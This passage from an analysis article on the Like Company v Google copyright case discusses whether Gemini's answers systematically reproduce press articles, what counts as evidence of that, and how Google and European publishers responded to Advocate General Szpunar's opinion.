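A single answer is poor evidence for or against systematic reuse. Because answers vary by chance, one harmless answer would be unsurprising even if half of all answers infringed, and one infringing answer could be a rare accident. A random sample would be much better evidence. If 300 independently chosen answers contained no infringement, a statistician could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. But Szpunar's test for the making available right concerns answers about a particular publication, so even a large sample spread over thousands of articles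 might miss one that Gemini regularly retells too closely.

Like Company does not need to prove systematic reuse to win on the reproduction right. According to the law firm CMS, the company seeks a finding that Google infringed, and one infringing answer could in principle justify that. In practice, frequency may matter for this right too, because Google can argue that an isolated failure is compatible with credible and effective measures. A pattern of close retellings would be much harder to explain that way.

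Like Company regards the dolphin story as only one example, so it may try to bring better ones when the case returns to Hungary, if Hungarian procedure allows it and the evidence still exists.

### How Google and publishers responded

Google's statement on the opinion, which Reuters published, is mostly about training. A spokesperson welcomed the EU's text and data mining exceptions as "vital for Europe's competitiveness" and acknowledged Szpunar's view that EU law permits training on publicly available information. That summary leaves out the conditions, including publishers' right to opt out. The spokesperson added that Gemini learns linguistic patterns and creates original output, and that publishers have extensive controls. But Gemini learns patterns during training, and the part of the opinion that could cost Google money concerns articles that Gemini retrieves afterwards.

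The European Publishers Council, which represents large media companies, focused on Google's power in search. Its executive director, Angela Mills Wade, said that publishers "should not have to choose between search visibility and protecting their rights". The council wants the law to distinguish between letting Google index an article and letting it write an answer that replaces the article. Szpunar draws much the same distinction when he rejects implied consent. But Mills Wade also objected to Google using its control over access to readers to obtain content for its AI services, and a ruling on the press publishers' right would not remove that control.
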